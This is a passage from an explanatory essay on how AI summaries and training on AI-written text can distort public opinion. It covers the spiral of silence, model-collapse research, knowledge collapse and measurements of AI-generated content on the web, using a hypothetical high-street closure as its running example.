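A majority can also sustain itself even if nobody changes their mind. In 1974 the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed that people watch which views seem to be gaining support and, fearing isolation, keep quiet when they feel outnumbered. Their silence makes their side look even smaller. AURA Lab's *spiral of silence* traces the idea to the 1965 West German election, when the two main parties were level in voting intentions but expectations about who would win swung sharply.

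Suppose 55% of residents favour the closure, everyone believes the digest, and people who think they are outnumbered post half as often as the others. If the first digest shows supporters ahead, the next comments split 55 to 22.5, or 71% in favour. If it shows opponents ahead, they split 27.5 to 45, or 38% in favour. Either result then repeats in every later round. The false majority lasts whenever the ratio between the two sides' real sizes is smaller than the ratio between their posting rates, which here is two to one.

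Chance can determine which side leads in the first digest. If the software writes it after five comments from randomly selected residents, opponents will be ahead 41% of the time, compared with about 16% after 101 comments.

Estimates of the effect's size vary widely. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (2018) combined 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants and found a correlation of 0.10 between feeling supported and speaking up, no weaker online than offline. That is roughly equivalent to 55% of people who feel supported speaking up, compared with 45% of those who don't. A gap that size could sustain a false majority only if opinion were split more closely than 55 to 45. The largest correlation, 0.34, was for conversations with family, friends or neighbours about issues that affect people's own lives, and a street closure may be one of those.

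*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (Zhao, Yang and Bernstein, 2025) found a larger effect in 439 survey responses about twelve political communities on Reddit. People who thought they were in the minority stayed silent 72% of the time and were half as likely to post as people who thought they were in the majority. They were more willing to post in communities they saw as diverse and less willing in those with stricter moderation. The researchers chose topics likely to cause disagreement, and participants described what they would do, so these figures probably overstate the effect in an ordinary thread.

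The same researchers found that 74.4% of links shared on the community r/politics had a liberal slant, while 58.6% of active members called themselves liberal. If all other members posted half as often as liberals, liberals would post 73.9% of the links. That is close to the observed share and may point to self-silencing, but a few prolific members or the choice of approved news sites could also produce the gap.

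Most studies measure people once, so they can detect silence but can't show whether it grows over time. In *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, Matthes used three waves of a survey on unemployment and found that changes in the perceived climate of opinion were related to changes in willingness to speak, as the theory predicts.

Digests may affect people differently from the comments themselves. *Polls Versus Commenters* (Nekmat, 2019) found in an experiment that people's willingness to speak depended on whether they agreed with the commenters in a forum, but not on whether they agreed with opinion polls. A digest that gives percentages looks like a poll but describes commenters, so it may or may not affect willingness to speak. The small experiment by Govers and colleagues didn't resolve this question.

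A digest may also change whom people compare themselves with. In models of the spiral of silence on social networks, such as the one in *The Sound of Silence in Social Networks* (2024), people judge which opinion is more common by their own contacts. An opponent of the closure whose friends all oppose it would feel free to speak. The same person could learn from a digest of the whole town that they are outnumbered.

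Some minorities speak up more instead. *Modeling Duelling Contagions of True and False Information* (2026) cites studies of online discussion about vaccination, racism and climate change in which "hardcore minorities" were unusually willing to share unpopular views while much of the majority stayed silent. If residents who felt outnumbered posted twice as often as the others, only 38% of the comments posted after a digest showing supporters ahead would be in favour. The next digest would show opponents ahead, and 71% of the comments after it would be in favour. Digests of the latest comments would keep reporting a change of majority even if no resident had changed their mind.

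## What happens when later models are trained on AI-shaped text?

In the slower form of the loop, developers train a new model on web text, some of which earlier models wrote. A view can then drop out of the new model's picture of public opinion even though nobody has changed their mind.

### Losing a view by chance

Suppose 5% of residents want the high street closed only at weekends, and a model learns about the dispute from 50 random comments. Each comment has a 95% chance of expressing some other view, so the chance that none expresses the weekend view is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The model then writes 50 comments by drawing at random from the mix it learned, the next model is trained on those alone, and the process repeats. The chance that the weekend view has disappeared is about 20% after two generations and about half after six. Once it disappears it can't return, because a model won't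 write a view that was missing from its training comments.

This resampling eventually removes every view but one, though it doesn't favour the majority on average. The weekend view's expected share stays at 5% each generation because its random gains offset its random losses. It also has a 5% chance of becoming the only view left. New human comments can bring back a lost view. If five of the 50 comments in each generation come from residents, the weekend view has a 23% chance of reappearing in each generation after it is lost.

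Numerical opinions can lose variety in the same way. Suppose someone fits a bell curve to 50 residents' estimates of how far the closure would cut injuries, draws 50 new estimates from the curve, fits another curve to those, and keeps repeating the process. The simplest variance formula measures the spread around the sample's own average instead of the true one, so its result tends to be slightly too small. With n estimates, the result averages (n − 1)/n of the true variance, or 98% here, so on average half the variance disappears in about 34 rounds.

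The curve still narrows when this bias is corrected. Each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves only 75% of the original. Over many rounds, the variance therefore shrinks towards zero. The centre of the curve also wanders, because each sample's average differs from the previous one by a random amount. The last model gives nearly the same estimate every time, and that estimate may be far from what residents thought.

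Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) proved this result for the corrected estimate and showed something similar in a language model. Their paper, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, is the founding work on model collapse. A model first loses rare material, which is called early collapse. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety.

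"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. The first model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia text and then generated a continuation of every passage in its training set. The next model was trained on those continuations, and the process was repeated. Later models predicted real Wikipedia text less well, but the loss was minor when each round kept a random 10% of the original text. Without any original text, the models got much worse, and by the ninth generation a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

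### Replacing old data or adding to it

The old web remains available when a developer trains a new model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters by training sequences of small language models on children's stories. In one version, each model's stories replaced the previous training set, and in the other they were added to it. Test error rose over the generations when the stories replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when they were added.

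They also worked out the difference exactly for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. If E is the error of the first model, then after n generations:

error when replacing data = E × n

error when accumulating data = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

After ten generations the error is 10E with replacement and 1.55E with accumulation, where it never exceeds 1.65E. Accumulation limits the error because the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the data, so its noise adds only E/n² to the squared error. More data alone doesn't limit the error. If the training set grows at the same pace but contains only the latest model's output, the total is E(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...), which reaches 2.9E after ten generations and grows without limit.

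The same arithmetic applies to the weekend view. If the original 50 comments stay in the pool, any view they contain stays too. The first random sample gives the view's share a typical error of 3.1 percentage points, which grows to only 3.9 however many generations follow. But if those 50 comments missed the view, accumulating AI text can't supply it.

Low average error can also hide the loss of details. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates faces, accumulation preserved broad differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear. A model could similarly lose a proposal to close the street only at weekends while still reporting the main split correctly.

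### What counts as collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, that collapse can occur when only 1% of the training data is synthetic. By collapse they mean that larger training sets stop improving the model. They also studied regression, and assumed that the synthetic data differ from real data by a fixed amount and keep a fixed share of the training set as it grows. When data are plentiful, the extra error is roughly:

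extra error = (synthetic share)² × error of a model trained only on synthetic data

When synthetic data makes up 1% of the training set, the extra error is a ten-thousandth of the error from training on synthetic data alone, and at 50% it is a quarter. More data can't remove this error, so the result is correct, but at 1% the error is far milder than the collapse in which a model outputs a list of jackrabbits.

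Turgeman and Tirer's newer theoretical study, *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), covers the case where synthetic data improves as the models do. Each new batch mixes human data with the latest model's output, without labels to show which is which, and is added to all the earlier data. If the share of human data in each batch is fixed and above zero, a bell-curve model eventually recovers the true average and variance. Even with no new human data, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n of the true value, where n is the size of the original human sample. For a sample of 50, that is 96%, whereas replacing the earlier data with each new batch would destroy nearly all the variance.

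However, the average can take a long time to improve. If models write less than half of each batch, it improves as quickly as it would with human data alone, and halving its squared error takes about twice as much data. If they write 90%, the equations imply that halving the squared error takes about 32 times as much data.

| Work | Assumption about the data | What counts as collapse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
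| Shumailov and colleagues | Model output replaces most or all earlier data | Rare material disappears, then most variety | Collapse |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Model output joins all earlier data | Error grows without limit | No collapse |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Synthetic data keep a fixed share and a fixed mismatch | Larger training sets stop helping | Collapse |
| Turgeman and Tirer | Model output and new human data join all earlier data | Estimates never reach the truth | No collapse |

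These results don't contradict each other. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers and argued that researchers often meant different things by the term. They consider it realistic to assume that training sets grow and improve, that synthetic text accumulates alongside human text, and that the human share falls. Under those conditions, they expect no catastrophic rise in average error, but they do expect models to lose some rare material. They don't know how much or how fast.

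Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that chance alone removes variety slowly from large datasets. In the simplest resampling model, the number of generations before only one outcome survives is proportional to the amount of data multiplied by its initial variety. With a quadrillion words and word fragments of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. This is reassuring about language in general but less so about opinions of the high street, because the web may contain only 50 comments about it.

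The largest experiment on mixed data is also mostly reassuring, but it covers a single generation. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. AI-rephrased web text did no detectable harm. When the data budget was large, models trained on a mix with one third rephrased text reached the same test error 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary web text. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch gave worse results, in line with predictions of collapse. Rephrased text keeps much of what a human wrote, which may explain the difference. A digest of 100 comments falls between these two types, because it has human sources but discards most of their content.

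Researchers now broadly agree that training each generation only on the last one's output destroys variety, and that keeping old data prevents runaway error in the standard models. Recent work concentrates on rare material and on how developers select data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) aims to forecast the chance that a model's coverage of rare cases falls below a chosen level, allowing for recovery between generations. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) shows that keeping old data can fail if an earlier screening step removed something relevant.

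### Selection works faster than chance

Developers usually filter web text before training on it, often by keeping text that resembles what a model considers likely. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) measured how such filtering affects rare words. Le started each generation from the original pretrained OPT-125m and trained it on the previous generation's output. After ten generations, the training text retained 57% of its rare words when Le kept a random half of the output, but 5% when Le kept the half to which the model assigned the highest probability.

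A filter that favours common wording resembles majority amplification, which also compounds quickly. Suppose each generation squares the odds between two sides, as Araújo's formula does when a = 2. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 after one generation, 84/16 after two and 96/4 after three, regardless of the number of comments. Sampling error would almost never produce such a change in a large dataset.

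Developers can introduce a similar bias when they generate text by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model prefers likely words. A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds between any two candidates for the next word. In the replacement experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, a lower temperature made errors grow faster. These odds apply to words rather than opinions, but a model that always picks the most likely continuation will seldom write the weekend proposal.

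Favouring rare text can preserve rare words but make a model's predictions worse. Le tried it with a basic model that predicts each word from the previous two, trained on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. After twelve generations, the training text kept 56% of its original rare words, compared with 20% without a filter. But the model predicted human text even less well than it did without filtering, because the filter also preserved the model's rare mistakes.

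New human text worked better, as the next table shows. It gives the share of rare words that remained in the training text.

| Human text in each generation | Basic model, after 12 generations | OPT-125m, after 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 59% |
| 10% | 49% | 69% |
| 30% | 75% | 81% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |

Random sampling of words almost perfectly explained the losses in the basic model. Without new human text, OPT-125m kept more than random sampling would predict, probably because each generation of the model started with the knowledge from its original training.

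### Who does the finding out?

All these remedies depend on people continuing to supply information, but people who can ask an AI may stop looking for it themselves. Researchers use the term knowledge collapse for the wider danger that society ends up with a narrow and possibly inaccurate set of ideas. Peterson, in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*, argues that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. This could happen even if no model were trained on another model's output.

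Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar's model, mentioned earlier, explains why individuals might let it happen. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version. When a doctor works through a difficult case, the effort helps the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. AI can replace the first benefit without supplying the second. If shared knowledge loses a fixed fraction of itself each year and effort replenishes it, the stock settles at a level proportional to effort:

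shared knowledge = (contribution per unit of effort × effort) / annual rate of loss

A lasting 25% fall in people's effort reduces the stock of shared knowledge by 25%. The AI draws on the same stock, so its answers get worse too. If people cut their effort sharply enough as AI improves, society can tip from having plenty of shared knowledge to having little. Beyond a certain point, more accurate AI could then leave people worse off.

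The outcome depends on how sharply people cut their effort, and Kallel and El Louadi note that the original paper doesn't estimate this. The best field evidence they cite comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers, where the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Programmers may have stopped working problems out, or moved the same reasoning to private chats. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems and shared those solutions.

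In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers described a version of this problem. In his population, people can either learn about the world themselves, which takes effort, or copy somebody else, which takes none. Copying spreads because it is easier. But the world changes, and information that is copied repeatedly goes out of date, so copying stops being an advantage once too few people are learning for themselves. At that point the population is no better off than if nobody had ever copied, a result now known as Rogers' paradox.

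Le applies the paradox to people who ask an AI. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it subtracts 0.3, leaving an investigator with 0.7. Asking the AI takes no effort and is worth a, the chance that its answer is correct. If a is above 0.7, more people ask and fewer investigate, which makes the next model less accurate. If a is below 0.7, people go back to investigating. The AI's accuracy therefore settles at 0.7, and people end up with the same payoff, on average, as they would have without it.

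To see how much investigating this takes, let u be the share of facts that change between one model and the next, and f the share of the training text that comes from people who found out for themselves. If copying is otherwise perfect:

a(k+1) = (1 − u)[f + (1 − f)a(k)]

With u at 5%, accuracy stays at 0.7 when f is about 12%. The share of people who must investigate is larger, because AI systems write some of the training text. If AI systems write 30% of the text, 17.5% of people must investigate, and if they write 60%, 31% of people must. If a model always states the majority answer in its training text, f must be 32% to keep the same accuracy, because statements of a new fact have to outnumber statements of the old one before the model repeats it.

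Two changes to the assumptions weaken the paradox. First, if learning costs differ between people, those with the highest costs gain from asking the AI. In one of Le's examples, the average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.84. Second, if people can check the AI's answer and investigate only when it is wrong, the average payoff settles at about 0.93 when a check costs 0.05. Le also reports a simulation by Collins and colleagues in which the AI tracks the population's average, much as an accurate digest would. The paradox held in that simulation too, until people could override the AI by learning for themselves. None of these results comes from observing real users.

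Le tested how outdated facts affect trained models, using 2,000 invented people who kept moving between cities. When 40% of them moved in each generation and only 30% of the text was new, models that started from the original pretrained version each time named an out-of-date city for 8% of people, and models that continued from the previous generation did so for 21%. Models trained entirely on current text did so for at most 3%. Support for a street closure can also change, so a model that has kept every view may still report last year's majority.

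### Several models or one

If one model loses a view, another may have kept it. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, tested whether a group of different models resists collapse better than a single model. They trained one model on 800,000 tokens (words and word fragments) of Wikipedia text, or split the same text at random between 2, 4 or 16 copies of the model. With 16 copies, each trained on 50,000 tokens. In each round, the models continued passages of text, and the researchers pooled and shuffled the output, then divided it equally between the models for the next round. Total data and computing budget stayed the same.

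They measured performance by how well the models predicted real Wikipedia text, averaged over the models and all rounds so far. The single model was best for up to three rounds with OPT-125m, and up to two with GPT-2, a similar model from OpenAI. Over ten rounds, a group of four was best with both. The group of 16 began poorly because each model had so little data, but it improved while the single model got worse.

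| Variation | Best number of models over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| OPT or GPT-2 with about 125 million parameters | 4 |
| OPT with 350 million parameters | 16 |

Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round narrowed the gaps between groups, but the best number of models still rose with the number of rounds in much the same way.

This supports variety between models, with some reservations. Splitting the data changes both how different the models are and how much text each one sees, and too much training on poor text is harmful in itself. In further tests, adding more models of the same kind did not prevent collapse, while a pair from different families did better than a pair from the same family. The main measure was how well the models predicted text, not how many views survived. Larger groups varied more in how well they predicted different passages, a sign of greater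 variety, but that variation shrank over the rounds in every group.

Splitting Wikipedia at random gives each model a different sample of the same material. Commercial models probably overlap far more in their training data, and several lean the same way politically, so ten chatbots may offer much less protection than ten independent models. A group of models also helps readers only if they consult more than one, or if the models are trained on each other's output, as they were here.

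### How far opinions behave like training data

The comparison works best for rare views on narrow subjects. If few people mention the weekend proposal, sampling or filtering can remove it from the next model, and readers who rely on that model may never hear of it.

But residents don't get all their opinions from text. A shopkeeper who takes deliveries on weekdays can think of a weekend closure without having read about one. Even after a chain of models has lost a view, the circumstances that produced it usually remain in the town, and they act like the permanent pull in the Friedkin-Johnsen model.

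Le's equations show how much this helps. Let φ be the chance that new human text contains a view, and σ the chance that the AI-written text passes it on if the previous model had it. If the view itself doesn't go out of date:

long-run share of models that have the view = φ / [1 − (1 − φ)σ]

If 5% of residents hold a view and each generation adds five new comments, the chance that at least one of those comments expresses the view (φ) is 23%. If the chance that the view carries over from one model to the next (σ) is 90%, about three quarters of models have the view in the long run. With no new comments, eventually none do.

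New events, such as a serious accident on the diversion route, would also give residents something to write about that no earlier model could have produced. That doesn't automatically correct what models learned before. When Le moved the source text on to new subjects, models lacked some of the new words but rarely repeated anything false. Outdated answers became common only when facts changed and the old versions stayed in circulation. A model might therefore learn about the accident and still repeat a figure for public support that predates it.

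The line between human and synthetic text is also less clear for opinions. A resident who reads in an AI summary that most people welcome the closure, then repeats it in a comment, has written human text that contains no new evidence about the town. Le's model includes this case, because people who ask the AI write down what it told them. A filter that removed every AI-written sentence would leave that comment. The share of AI text online, which the next section examines, is therefore an incomplete measure of how much independent human opinion remains.

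Finally, the loop can run without retraining. A digest of this morning's posts may include several that paraphrase yesterday's digest. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a simple form of this, in which a fixed model repeatedly processes its own output. The variety of sentences doesn't have to fall in this process and can even increase. The outcome depends on how the model transforms each text, so the theorems about accumulating training data don't apply.

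With live retrieval, a view about the high street can disappear from the digest more quickly, but it can also return more quickly. If the digest leaves out the weekend proposal on Monday, people who rely on it have no reason to discuss the idea on Tuesday. But if one resident posts it again on Wednesday, it can return in that evening's digest, provided the software retrieves the post and includes it in the summary.

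## How much of what AI summarizes was written by AI?

About a quarter of the pages on the open web contain text that a language model wrote or edited, according to the largest measurement so far. The share is higher among new pages and lower on the sites that other sites link to most. Researchers know much less about comments, posts and reviews, which opinion summaries depend on most directly.

### Old pages and new pages

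*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public web archive that AI developers also use for training. The snapshots were taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The study used AI detectors, which estimate whether a model wrote a text, and corrected for their errors. In the August 2026 snapshot, about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text. That share had grown by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then.

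AI text is much more common on some kinds of web pages than on others. The estimate was 33% for pages only in English and 17% for pages with no English. By domain, it was 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, and about 6% for .gov and .edu.

These figures include pages that people wrote long before chatbots existed. The share is higher among new pages. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) used the Internet Archive to sample English-language websites by the month they first appeared, and classified about 35% of those from mid-2025 as AI-generated or AI-assisted. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) found signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English pages from July 2026, but on 35% of those published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Pew's 35% figure covers only pages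 with a publication date in their code, which are 10% to 15% of pages and, according to the study's methodology, not a random subset.

The marketing agency Graphite reports the highest share. It found that about half of new articles, blog posts and listicles were written mainly by AI, and that this proportion had barely changed for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). That is far below a 2022 Europol estimate, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025), that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026.

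The share of all pages that contain AI text can rise even when the share among new pages stays the same. Suppose 10% of archived pages contain AI text, new pages replace a fifth of the archive each year, and half of the new pages contain AI text every year. After one year, the overall share is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted websites whose prose is mostly AI-written. These made up 2.0% of the sites that first appeared in Common Crawl in late 2022, 25.0% of those from the first half of 2025, and 20.9% of those from January to July 2026. The recent fall may not be real, because the detector misses text from the newest models.

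### News, Wikipedia and forums

Newspapers use less AI text than the web as a whole, though local papers use more than national ones. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. An AI detector classified 5.2% of them as AI-written and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The combined rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones, so an answer engine summarizing news about a street closure will probably draw on more AI-written reporting than one summarizing news about a presidential election. Readers usually can't tell when an article used AI, since only seven of the 200 flagged articles that the researchers examined by hand disclosed it.

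In the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion pieces for AI use, compared with 0.7% of news articles from the same period. Many of the flagged pieces came from prominent guest writers, including senators and chief executives. AI authorship doesn't make an opinion fake, since a politician who asks a chatbot to draft an article on tariffs may still hold the view in it.

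The available estimates for Wikipedia and forums are older. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites evidence, apparently from *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024), that AI may have written more than 5% of new English Wikipedia articles. It also cites estimates from *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024) of roughly 40% for contributions on Medium and Quora and 2.5% for Reddit. The Reddit posts in that study end in July 2024.

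| Material | Sample | Method | AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | 5.1 million pages | Two detectors, corrected for errors | 24%, August 2026 |
| English web pages (Bestvater and colleagues) | 10,000 pages per snapshot | One detector, uncorrected | 10%, July 2026 |
| New English websites (Dolezal and colleagues) | Monthly samples from the Internet Archive | One detector, uncorrected | 35%, mid-2025 |
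| New articles and blog posts (Graphite, in Axios) | Articles from Common Crawl | Detector scores | About 50%, early 2026 |
| US newspaper articles (Russell and colleagues) | 186,507 articles | One detector, uncorrected | 9.1%, summer 2025 |
| New English Wikipedia articles (cited in *Machines in the Crowd?*) | New articles | Detector | Over 5%, 2024 |
| Reddit posts (cited in *Machines in the Crowd?*) | 982,000 posts | One detector | 2.5%, January 2022 to July 2024 |

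Product reviews are missing from the table. Visokay and colleagues excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, which rules out most single reviews, comments and posts. A page that lists many reviews can pass the limit, but the detector scores it as one document and can't show which reviews a model wrote. Common Crawl also can't reach content behind logins or inside apps, including much of social media.

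### How researchers estimate the share

Most studies classify one document at a time and count the results. A detector makes two kinds of error. It flags some human text, at a false-positive rate f, and it catches only a share s of the AI text. The share it flags is therefore a mixture:

share flagged = s × true share + f × (1 − true share)

Rearranging gives the correction:

true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

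False positives matter most when AI text is rare. In tests on text known to be human, the detector behind the Reddit estimate wrongly flagged 1.7% of Reddit posts. If the published 2.5% is an uncorrected count, the detector flagged 25 of every 1,000 posts, and people probably wrote about 17 of those. That leaves eight, or 0.8%. The error rate is uncertain, though. From January to November 2022, before ChatGPT, the detector flagged only about 1.3% of Reddit posts, and using that as the false-positive rate leaves 12 posts, or 1.2%. At either rate, more than half of the flagged posts would have come from people. False positives hardly affect the estimate for Medium. If the detector flags 400 of 1,000 articles there and has a false-positive rate of 1.8%, people wrote only about 11 of the 400.

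Checking several pages from the same source together makes a detector less likely to flag human writing as AI or to miss AI writing. In tests by He and Govindan, which judged 15 pages per site together, only 0.12% of human-written sites were wrongly flagged. This method can't be used for a resident who posts only once.

The other approach compares how often words appear in a collection with how often they appear in text known to be written by humans or by AI, without classifying individual documents. Suppose "crucial" appears in 2 of every 1,000 human sentences and 12 of every 1,000 AI sentences. If it appears in 4 of every 1,000 sentences in a new collection, then AI wrote about (4 − 2)/(12 − 2) = 20% of the sentences in that collection. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) describes the full version, which finds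 the mixture of human and AI writing that makes the observed text most likely. The method becomes less accurate if people start to use the words that are more common in AI text, as the next section discusses.

The two approaches can give similar estimates. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) applied both to computer science papers from 2023 to 2025 on arXiv, a site where researchers share their work. For review papers, the word-frequency method estimated the AI-written share at 21.4% and a detector estimated it at 20.0%. For other papers, the estimates were 14.0% and 11.4%.

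Estimates for the web differ more. Visokay and colleagues estimated 33% for English pages in the summer of 2026 and the Pew researchers estimated 10%, although both used Common Crawl and the same open detector from Pangram. Correcting Pew's figure for a 1% false-positive rate and a detector that catches 72% of AI text raises it only to about 13%. Much of the remaining gap may come from which pages each team counted. Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, about 42% of those captured. If those pages contained no AI text and were equally common among English pages, including them would lower the 33% to about 19%. The teams also extracted text differently and used different cut-offs.

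Visokay and colleagues put their overall figure between 22.9% and 24.4%, a range that allows for sampling and detector error but not for choices like these. Their model implies that their second detector, Binoculars, flagged AI-written web pages hardly more often than human-written ones, so the overall figure depends mainly on Pangram's results.

Detectors also need updating as new models come out. When He and Govindan built test websites with GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and several other 2026 models, their method, which relies on Binoculars, recognised none of them. A commercial detector from Pangram correctly classified all 660 blog posts they tried from a newly updated AI website builder, but using it on 100,000 sites would have cost more than $100,000. A study that uses a cheap, unchanging detector could therefore report a plateau while AI text is still increasing.

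### What people and answer engines actually reach

AI text affects readers only if they open the pages it is on. Visokay and colleagues divided websites into six tiers by PageRank, which estimates the share of time a person would spend on a site if they followed links at random. AI text was on 11.6% of pages in the top tier, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union, and 27.5% in the bottom tier, which includes a pizza restaurant and a Swedish rabbit breeder. The top tier has about 4% of the pages but would receive 30% of the person's time. Combining these figures suggests that pages with AI text would receive between 15% and 21% of that time, somewhat less than their 24% share of all pages. Real readers don't follow links at random, though, so published traffic data would give a better estimate.

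In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four answer engines 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract text from 19,154 of the sources the engines cited, and Pangram's detector classified about 16% of these as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

The researchers treat 16% as a minimum. On 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, the detector missed about 31%. If it missed the same proportion of AI-written articles among the cited sources, the true share would be about 23%. Nearly all the AI-written sources came from sites outside the 25 most cited, and the answer to a question about one town's high street would probably depend heavily on such sites.

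These figures could simply reflect how much AI text is online, so they don't show that answer engines prefer it. The evidence from ordinary search is mixed. In 2025, He and Govindan collected Bing's top 20 results for 10,000 how-to questions. Sites dominated by AI text made up 13.6% of the sites they could classify, and their median position was 12th, compared with 11th for other sites. Bing therefore didn't favour these sites or push them down much. Graphite, by contrast, found that AI-written articles do much worse than human ones in search, according to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026).

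A cleaner test gives a search program two versions of the same passage, one written by a person and one by a model, and checks which it ranks higher. In early tests, dense retrievers, which match questions to passages by meaning, tended to rank the AI version higher. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) traced this bias to training. Before supervised training, a retriever called Contriever ranked a relevant human passage first for 27.7% of questions about scientific claims and a relevant AI passage first for 22.7%. After it was trained on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search questions and answers, the figures were 24.0% for human passages and 31.0% for AI passages. Other retrievers had no consistent bias before this training, but all favoured AI text after it.

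*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) argues that good answers in the training data share surface features with AI writing, so the retriever learns to rank text with those features higher. Xion and Nejdl found little support for an earlier explanation, that retrievers favor AI text because it is more predictable. In their tests, predictability matched relevance hardly better than chance. Search programs that match words rather than meanings do not consistently favor AI or human text, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). The AI passages in Xion and Nejdl's tests came from Llama 2, a model from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller for text from current models.

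An answer engine can also pick up more AI text without selecting for it. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines tend to return less popular sites than traditional search engines do, and that 37% of the sites they returned were missing from traditional results. If less popular sites are also less central in the web's network of links, they contain more AI text.

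### How the text itself has changed

Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes on pages published since ChatGPT's release were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in early 2023. Oxford commas were up 63%, and words that models use especially often, such as "delve" and "testament", had more than doubled. The size of these increases depends on the starting point, and the early 2023 samples must have been small because the pages could be only a few months old. Measured from the second half of 2023, use of those words rose by only 21% and Oxford commas by 30%, while em dashes rose by 166%.

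Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to each other in meaning than other websites were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was 0.70, compared with 0.34. At those scores, going from no AI text to 35% would raise the web's average from 0.34 to about 0.47. A system that judged the public mood from web pages could therefore report growing optimism even if the public mood had not changed.

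They found no statistically significant link between the amount of AI text and factual accuracy, variety of style or the number of links to other sites. Most US adults they surveyed believed that accuracy and variety of style were declining. However, Russell and colleagues found more invented claims in newspaper articles flagged as AI-written, so particular kinds of writing may have problems that don't show up in the average for the whole web.

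None of these studies can show that AI caused the changes. Months with more AI text also had more positive pages, but anything else that rose between 2022 and 2025 would show the same pattern. AI-written sites are also more often commercial. He and Govindan found that 80% had a clear financial motive, compared with 60% of other sites, and a page that sells roof repairs is likely to be positive whoever writes it. The experiment by Tsirtsis and colleagues, described earlier, is better evidence of cause because it compared the same post before and after a model edited it.

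Similarity in meaning is also only a rough guide to the range of viewpoints. Dolezal and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.07 for AI sites and 0.05 for the rest, on a scale where identical texts score 1, so random websites have little in common whether or not AI wrote them. To find out whether AI narrows debate, researchers would need to collect pages about a single dispute and count the positions and reasons in them.

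### Surveys, comment sections and simulated polls

A good opinion survey should be able to correct a misleading summary because it asks people directly, but AI can answer surveys too. A respondent might tick their own answer and then ask a chatbot to write the explanation. The percentages would still be right, but the chatbot would have supplied the reasons. A program that poses as a respondent does more harm because it changes the percentages.

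A small number of these programs can change the result of a close poll. If 520 of 1,000 real residents favour the high-street closure and 480 oppose it, 41 automated answers against it, less than 4% of the total, would put opponents ahead. Even programs with no political purpose can distort a survey if they all use a model with the same lean. Suppose 55% of real respondents support the closure, but the model answers yes only 30% of the time. If it supplies a tenth of the answers, the survey will show 52.5% support. A larger survey with the same share of automated answers would have the same error.

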